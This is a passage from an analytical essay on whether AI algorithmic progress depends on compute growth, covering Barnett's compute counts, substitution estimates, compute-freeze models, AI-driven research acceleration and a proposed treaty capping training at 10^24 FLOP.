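Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, made the best-known version of the causal objection in comments on two of the posts discussed earlier. Under *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, Branwen argued that measuring how much less compute newer methods need to match an old score helps forecast how quickly the cost of a given capability will fall, but doesn't show how many of those methods people would have found if compute had stayed expensive.

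Branwen thinks scarce compute would have pushed researchers towards small adjustments with no lasting value. They would also have lacked the compute for the trial and error that produces a breakthrough, most of which they leave out of the published paper. Some good ideas would have appeared with tests too small to persuade anyone to take them up. Another commenter recalled that DeepMind tried something like 17 configurations of AlphaGo before one worked, and might not have run them all at twice the price.

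In the discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Branwen called algorithmic progress "'compute' in a trenchcoat" and said it would stagnate as soon as compute did.

The first argument is correct, because counting the compute in final runs can't establish what caused the discoveries. The claim that progress would stagnate is much stronger and needs its own evidence. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds a similar assumption into a model where investment in compute spills over into better algorithms. It uses the fact that compute and METR's time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. But this doesn't establish the spillover, because other inputs grew too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total staff of frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and more researchers could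 also have produced more methods.

### Small runs and cheap discoveries

A commenter under Wentworth's post replied to Branwen that research needs many fairly small runs rather than one big one. In the other discussion, the commenter who cited the Chinchilla scaling laws added that researchers generally know how a large run will turn out after extrapolating the curves from small runs.

Branwen had anticipated this reply, arguing that if small runs were enough, the deep learning revolution should have started long before graduate students could afford graphics chips. A researcher on the vision study pointed out that the largest runs have grown so fast that an experiment can look modest beside them and still take a tremendous amount of compute.

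Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much compute published discoveries took. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier versions. For each one, he used the original paper to add up the compute for every model its researchers had trained, including the ablations. He also recorded the combined speed of their chips. Six of his examples show the range of both measures.

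| Innovation | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Chip speed (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into tokens) | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| AdamW optimiser | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | no figure |
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO (divides a model's training memory among chips) | negligible | 50,000 |

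A quarter of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to discover. Many of these perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can check the result without training a whole model. Checking may still require many chips for a short time, as with ZeRO.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a compute cap. Capping total operations at GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out about half of them, as would capping hardware at the equivalent of eight H100 chips. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

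These estimates have errors in both directions. Researchers under a cap would have used their compute more carefully, so some of the excluded innovations might still have been possible. On the other hand, the papers leave out failed experiments, early exploration, the earlier research each innovation built on and, in many cases, the later work that confirmed it in larger models.

The missing compute could be large. The biggest model in the Transformer paper used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than half of Barnett's total for that paper. At OpenAI, by comparison, final runs accounted for a tenth of research and development spending. If the true totals were ten times higher, the Transformer would still be below the GPT-2 cap of roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, but FlashAttention would exceed it.

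The count also weights RMSNorm and the Transformer equally, so losing half of the innovations doesn't necessarily mean losing half of the progress. The Transformer survives the cap, which suggests that more than half of the progress would too. But much of the Transformer's advantage appears only in large runs, so a developer who was also subject to the cap would have gained far less from it.

The compute used for each discovery is also rising. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, it grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). The speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips can't account for all the growth. If these trends continue, the median innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and even much looser caps could then slow research.

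### Chips frozen in 2011

Branwen doubts that the same discoveries would simply have come at half the speed if computers had stopped improving in about 2011. At half speed, AlphaGo's successor would have beaten the best human players in about 2023, and GPT-4 would have arrived a decade later.

We can check parts of this with rough arithmetic. The Nvidia GTX 590, a high-end graphics card of 2011, had a peak speed of about 2.5 trillion operations a second. Google's researchers ran the Transformer experiments on eight P100 chips, each about four times as fast. On eight GTX 590s, the published runs would have taken about four times as long, and the limited memory would have made the largest models awkward to train. The freeze would not have prevented AlexNet, because its developers used two GTX 580 cards, which Nvidia released in 2010.

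GPT-3 would have been much harder to train on GTX 590s. OpenAI used V100 chips, each with about 50 times the peak speed of a GTX 590, so the same number of old cards would have needed about two years instead of two weeks. Slow connections between the cards would have made training even slower. Wentworth cites a public estimate of GPT-4's training compute that is roughly 20 to 40 times GPT-3's, which implies 40 to 80 years on 10,000 GTX 590s. A company could have bought more cards, since the thought experiment limits chip technology but not budgets, but it would have had to risk that money before anyone had seen a large language model work.

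Branwen is therefore right that progress would not have just continued at half speed. The early discoveries would have come somewhat later, and those that depended on very large runs might not have come at all. But the arithmetic doesn't support the broader claim that most of the clever innovations would never have happened. The arithmetic covers only the published experiments, though, and we don't know how many of the earlier failed experiments the researchers could have run on the old cards.

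### The claim that compute explains more than half

Branwen also wrote that studies of the causal impact of compute put its share above 50%, but did not name one. The closest match is *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), although nothing in the comment confirms the connection. The paper found that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration.

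Among chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Variation in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. But programs and computers improved over the same decades, so some of the gain attributed to computing power may have come from better programs.

The engineers who built IBM's chess computer Deep Blue planned on gaining 200 rating points from each tenfold increase in speed. Chess programs' compute grew by about 38% a year, which is 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a log scale and would add 28 points a year. Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, so compute would account for about three-quarters of the gain. However, Thompson and colleagues also cite a finding that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the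 level of world champion Garry Kasparov, several years before Deep Blue beat him with vastly more compute.

More importantly, the chess study counts the compute a program uses when it plays but leaves out the compute its programmers used to develop it. So the 88% is another accounting share and doesn't measure the effect Branwen had in mind.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) addresses discovery more directly. It estimates how researchers and computing equipment together produced new ideas in two fields that had adopted deep learning. New ideas in these fields depended notably more on capital, which here means computing, than they did in ordinary American research and development. This supports the direction of Branwen's claim but does not establish a share above one half for AI as a whole.

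Branwen treats 50% as a loose lower bound on compute's share, because the retraining method leaves out the help that faster computers give to research. Counting that help does raise compute's share. But methods also affect compute, since developers buy more chips when they have a method that uses them well. Causal shares also don't have to add up to 100%. In the earlier example with a total gain of 45 points, removing the extra compute reduced the gain by 35 points and removing the new method reduced it by 25, so each was responsible for more than half.

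### Replacing experiments with researchers

If compute for experiments became scarce, a lab could hire more researchers, or use AI systems as researchers, and have them choose each experiment more carefully. Economists describe how well one input replaces another with a production function. A common form is

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research, K is research compute, L is researchers' labour, and γ sets the relative weight of compute and labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for scarce compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits F however much there is of the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

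For a lab that starts with one unit of each input, equal weights give these results:

| σ | Research with 10 times the labour | Research with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

At σ = 0.5, even unlimited labour would only double the output. At σ = 0, extra labour adds nothing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a lab minimises its costs, the production function implies

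ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

The wage of a researcher is w, and the price of compute is r. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a lab should use more compute per researcher, and the size of that response gives σ. The estimate of σ from 27 yearly observations is 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes.

Their second version changes the unit of compute. An experiment that was informative for GPT-2 may reveal little about GPT-4, so researchers may need experiments that grow with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ was then −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make the inputs perfect complements.

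The results differ because the price of an operation fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. If operations become half as expensive and the largest training run grows fourfold, an experiment of a fixed size costs half as much, but one at the frontier costs twice as much. In the data, labs used far more compute per employee as operations became cheaper, which looks like substitution. But the cost of frontier experiments rose faster than the cost of researchers, and labs did not cut back on those experiments in favour of people, which looks like complementarity.

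I don't think the second estimate is strong evidence of complementarity, because the data don't include the labs' actual research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This fixes the number of frontier experiments by assumption. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, as a control and inside the research compute it is supposed to explain. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

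The first estimate is fragile too. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe the alternative results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the boundary between substitutes and complements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Testing methods at scale

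The choice between the two versions depends on how small an experiment can be and still predict the full-sized result. Whitfill and Wu represent this with a factor, x. If experiments at a thousandth of the frontier's compute are predictive, x is 1,000, and a lab with enough research compute for one full-sized run can do 1,000 useful experiments instead. Their estimates hold x fixed. If researchers got better at extrapolating from small runs, x would rise and the same chips would support more research.

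Small experiments can overstate or understate a method's value at scale. They make strict data filters look better than they would in large models trained for a long time, and they can lead researchers to drop a method that helps only at scale. Extrapolating from several small runs catches some of these errors, but the trend may change at larger scales. Published successes also make small-scale testing look more reliable than it is, because papers rarely report the changes that stopped helping as scale increased.

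Labs therefore test promising ideas at increasing sizes. Suppose a lab tries 1,000 ideas, each at 1/10,000 of the compute of its final run, then the best 50 at 1/100 each, and then the best five at 1/10 each. The three stages use 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5 of the final run's compute. The lab rejects 950 ideas in the first stage, which uses less than a tenth of the experimental compute. So most experiments can be small while most experimental compute goes to larger ones.

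If the lab then doubles the size of its final run and keeps the same fractions, each test also takes twice as much compute. With a fixed research budget, it can test only half as many ideas. A lab that believes its small tests are reliable can keep them at their old size, but to check that, it has to train some large models.

A final training run can also help developers discover methods. GPT-3, for example, showed other developers how much a larger Transformer could do, but all the compute for that run is usually counted as training compute.

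## What the choice of method changes in forecasts and compute limits

If training compute stopped growing because chips ran short or governments capped it, developers would have to rely on better methods. Forecasters can't use the usual split between algorithmic and compute-driven progress to predict how fast models would then improve, because the same record of progress is consistent with opposite forecasts.

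### Two models with the same history

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two formulas. Here C stands for capability, not compute, while A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

The first is the usual assumption that a better method multiplies the value of any amount of compute. In the second, min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so a better method helps only while there is enough compute to use it. Cunningham and colleagues offer the second as an extreme case of methods that favour large runs.

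Suppose A and T both start at 1 and triple every year. Capability grows ninefold a year under either formula, and dividing capability by compute gives an estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year. After the third year, compute stops growing but researchers keep improving A.

| Year | T | A | Capability, A × T | Capability, min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
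| 2 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 81 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | 729 | 729 |
| 4 | 27 | 81 | 2,187 | 729 |
| 5 | 27 | 243 | 6,561 | 729 |

Capability keeps tripling under the first formula but stops tripling immediately under the second. The analyst could not have foreseen that stop from the first three years of data.

The methods from years 4 and 5 would still be useful. If compute jumped to 243 units in year 5, capability would be 59,049 under both formulas. Under the second, this ninefold increase in compute would raise capability 81-fold, so the end of a freeze could change capability much more abruptly than the freeze itself.

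Freezing the methods instead makes no such difference. If A stays at 27 while compute keeps tripling, capability grows threefold a year either way.

Cunningham and colleagues say the MIT comparison of LSTMs and Transformers shows conclusively that the first formula is wrong. That seems too strong for an extrapolation from runs on eight chips, and MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* says only that the findings "may imply" that compute scaling drives apparent algorithmic progress. The second formula doesn't fit the experiments either, because the Transformer already beat the LSTM in the smallest runs. The actual relationship probably lies between the two formulas, so a wide range of forecasts remains possible.

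### Whether researchers would find methods for small runs

Researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because compute was growing, which would be an example of what economists call directed technical change. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a world where researchers know which architectures would lead to superintelligence but lack the compute to use them. They suggest that we don't live in that world because researchers short of compute would have had no reason to look for such architectures and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing for a long time, researchers, or AI systems doing research, might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

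This is a good reason not to treat the second formula as a law of nature, but it doesn't show that good small-scale methods exist. Josephson notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had far less compute than Meta, gained most from methods that work best at scale. This is weak evidence against directed research, because DeepSeek was short of chips only compared with its richest rivals.

The contest to train the smallest version of GPT-2 is closer to the right test, because contestants sped up training 31-fold without making the model bigger. But they could borrow ideas from a field whose compute was growing.

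A commenter on Josephson's summary objected that the three largest advances it identifies were all first developed at tiny scale. If so, researchers could keep finding large-scale methods during a freeze, which would raise A in the second formula but not C. This wouldn't make those methods useful in small runs.

### Acceleration without more compute

AI systems that do AI research could make the difference between the formulas much larger. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that the first systems able to fully automate AI development might create dramatically better ones within months, even with fixed computing power. It acknowledges that fixed compute limits the number of experiments and that training each new generation takes time, but replies in part that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more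 efficient. That reply is weaker if much of the historical gain came from larger runs.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how far AI research is from sustaining its own acceleration, meaning that progress would keep speeding up without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. They multiply three numbers, and the condition holds if the product is greater than 1:

- **Return to research:** the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They take both to be threefold a year, so the ratio is 1.
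- **Response of research to capability:** the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- **Response of capability to algorithms:** about 6.5 index points for each e-fold (2.7-fold) gain in algorithmic efficiency, or 15 points for a tenfold gain.

The second number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if replacing the older model with the newer one raised the company's research productivity by more than about 15%.

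To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. They assume the benefit started near zero with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and they then spread the fourfold gain over the 16 index points between that model and Opus 4.8. Each point therefore raises productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09).

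They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes people's own tasks, and labour is only one input to research. But 9% is an average, and the benefit of each point appears to be rising, so the latest models could be well above it.

Nobody measured the third number, which is a more basic problem. Cunningham and colleagues took the 6.5 from the relationship between index scores and training compute, and assumed that algorithms have the same effect as compute. That assumption holds if capability depends only on the product A × T. They acknowledge that it can fail if methods give larger gains in large runs.

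In the second formula, capability equals T² once A is larger than T, so a 1% increase in compute raises capability by about 2% and a 1% improvement in algorithms doesn't raise it at all. An analyst who assumed that algorithms affect capability as much as compute does would use 2 where the correct number is 0, and no increase in research productivity would sustain an acceleration. In a milder case, where algorithms have half the effect of compute, the required increase in research productivity doubles to about 31% per point.

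The estimate is just as sensitive to the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year and research inputs still triple, the requirement is 42% per point. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, Ho's recent estimate for training as a whole, the requirement is only 7%, below the 9% "observed". Research inputs have probably grown faster lately, which would push the requirement back up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. Because the figures behind the estimate are so uncertain, comparing 9% with 15% is a useful way to organise the question but poor evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration isn't happening.

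Tests of AI research agents give some support to the cautious conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small GPT-2-style model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% speedup. The data on the agents' progress come from a single run.

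Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms argue that such algorithms could make rapid progress at fixed compute either less or more likely. Rapid progress could be less likely because past progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, and future progress may be similarly slow. But it could be more likely if each level of compute opens up a new pool of possible methods, since past progress would then be a poor guide to what researchers would find at a higher level. For example, a burst of AI-driven research with runs of 10³² FLOP might find many methods that were unavailable at 10²⁷.

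By analogy, the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, but people can do calculations that no other primate can. There is also more to gain from organising 10,000 people well than from organising 10. These comparisons make it plausible that the pools grow, but they don't show how many good methods any pool contains. The argument is a better reason to widen the range of forecasts than to raise the central one.

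### Time horizons when discovery depends on compute

The formulas above let A keep growing after compute stops. Whitfill and colleagues instead make algorithmic progress depend on compute for experiments. With E for experimental compute, their assumption is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves. A larger λ means extra experimental compute helps more, and a larger β means new ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate.

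In their model, METR's time horizon depends on the product A × T. Its growth rate is then

horizon growth = 0.454 × (growth of T + 0.95 × growth of E)

The 0.454 comes from comparing models of different sizes, and the 0.95 is a separate estimate of λ/β for OpenAI. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves horizon growth. With human researchers added to the model, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

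Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, as reported in the press. Those projections have compute growing at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. In their forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them must happen after compute growth has slowed.

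These delays are more informative than the dates, because the horizon has grown faster since late 2024 than the trend used to project the dates. The delays still depend on a straight-line relationship between the logarithm of the horizon and the logarithm of compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and found a roughly straight line with a similar slope in each family. The line levelled off somewhat at the top, and when they allowed for this, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

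METR was more optimistic in its original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It expected compute limits to slow the horizon's growth somewhat, and more investment in algorithms to partly offset them. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, a lab can't offset compute limits just by hiring people or running AI researchers, because experimental compute is the only input to discovery. That assumption rules out a self-sustaining software acceleration, so the forecast can't be evidence against one. Whitfill and Wu made the main attempt to measure how well researchers can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

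The model also gives a less abrupt result for a complete freeze than either of the two formulas. Suppose A was tripling every year, E then stops growing, and β is 1. (This β is only illustrative, since Whitfill and colleagues need only the ratio λ/β.) A then rises by a fixed amount each year and is about 6.5 times as high after five years, compared with 243 times if it had kept tripling.

If a limit applied only to training runs, E could still grow. By the horizon formula, about 49% of the growth would remain (0.95/1.95). But this estimate again assumes that A multiplies T at any scale. A complete forecast would need to include both kinds of dependence on compute, because developers may need compute both to find a method and to benefit from it.

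### A cap of 10²⁴ operations

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most explicit use of an algorithmic rate in policy, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for smaller ones.

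A fixed compute cap allows more capable models as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after five years a run at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP can match a run of 3⁵ × 10²⁴, or about 2.4 × 10²⁶, FLOP that uses the original methods. If it falls 1.5-fold a year, the equivalent is only about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Yearly gain | What a 10²⁴ run is worth after five years, in FLOP with the original methods | FLOP then needed to match an original 10²⁴ run |
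|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 2.5 | 9.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²² |
| 3 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |

Scher and colleagues list the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers under the cap could match that run after 1.3 years at the threefold rate, or after 3.4 years at the 1.5-fold rate.

The last column matters for enforcement. An unmonitored run of 10²² FLOP can do what a run at the cap could do at the start after a little over four years if algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, but only after more than eleven years if it grows 1.5-fold a year.

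The treaty would also ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same chips could get the same result in six days after five years. They would need more than six months if the yearly gain were 1.5-fold.

Neither rate is reliable at 10²⁴ FLOP. The threefold rate comes from models published between 2012 and 2023, when compute was growing fast, so it probably includes some of the effect of larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues take the 1.5-fold rate from the MIT work, where it is the annual estimate for small-scale runs; the estimate for the frontier is 2.5-fold. The small-scale runs used many orders of magnitude less compute than the cap, and the frontier estimate describes runs that got larger every year.

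Capped training runs would be large enough to benefit from the large-scale methods already known, but the advantage of those methods wouldn't grow because the runs would stay the same size. Nobody has measured the yearly gain from new methods under those conditions.

The true rate could be higher than threefold. The treaty would leave existing models in use, including some trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers could train capped models on the outputs of these models if the rules allowed it. Developers could also improve post-training or let models use more inference compute. Neither estimate includes these gains. At Ho's tenfold rate for all of training, the cap would become almost meaningless within five years.

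The table also assumes the same factor at every scale. Methods that favour large runs save less compute for a developer trying to match an old result with a small hidden run than for one training at the cap. The last column therefore probably overstates the danger from small runs more than the middle column overstates the danger from runs at the cap.

### Restricting research as well as compute

Because of the threefold rate, Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research as well as training. They describe this as controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that otherwise the smallest group of chips that authorities must track would shrink by two-thirds every year, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. Inspectors would check that training runs between the two thresholds used only approved methods.

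Forethought replies that if most past improvements depended on scale, the threefold rate is too high for a world with capped training runs. A cap would then stay effective for longer, and the case for banning research would be weaker. The reply depends partly on Forethought's belief that post-training also works better at scale, though it admits there is no conclusive evidence for this.

Barnett infers from his count of past innovations that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress much in rival countries. Even if he is right, a country short of chips might discover or copy every new method and still get little benefit from those that need large training runs.

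Forethought's reply answers only one of the three reasons that Scher and colleagues give for restricting research. Another is the risk of sudden breakthroughs, for which they cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. At 2017 compute levels, the MIT curves imply a far larger gain, about 91-fold in the version of the paper that Forethought cites and 77-fold in the current one. If those curves are right, steady progress threatens a cap less than the treaty assumes, and a single discovery threatens it more. The remaining reason is that some approach other than deep learning might need far less compute, and the history of Transformers is almost no evidence about that.

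Other plans would let compute grow but try to slow algorithmic progress. The AI Futures Project recommends, rather than predicts, the scenario in *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Forethought, the plan would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress.

Forethought doubts that this would work if the important methods depend on scale, because larger runs make such methods easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would stand out in 2026, since it might be 100 times better than an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one. Researchers would need less skill to find it, and more compute would keep giving them new methods to look for.

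In the MIT curves, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. If an undiscovered method gained on today's Transformers at the same rate, its advantage would grow about 200-fold between 10²⁶ and 10³² FLOP. Delaying its discovery until 2035 would make the jump larger.

The plan could still work despite this, because a method can be easy to notice only if somebody is allowed to try it. Runs of 10³² FLOP would need enormous data centres, where inspectors could check the training code as well as the number of chips. Small experiments elsewhere would be a harder problem, since researchers could use them to find a promising method and extrapolate its advantage long before anyone approved a large run.
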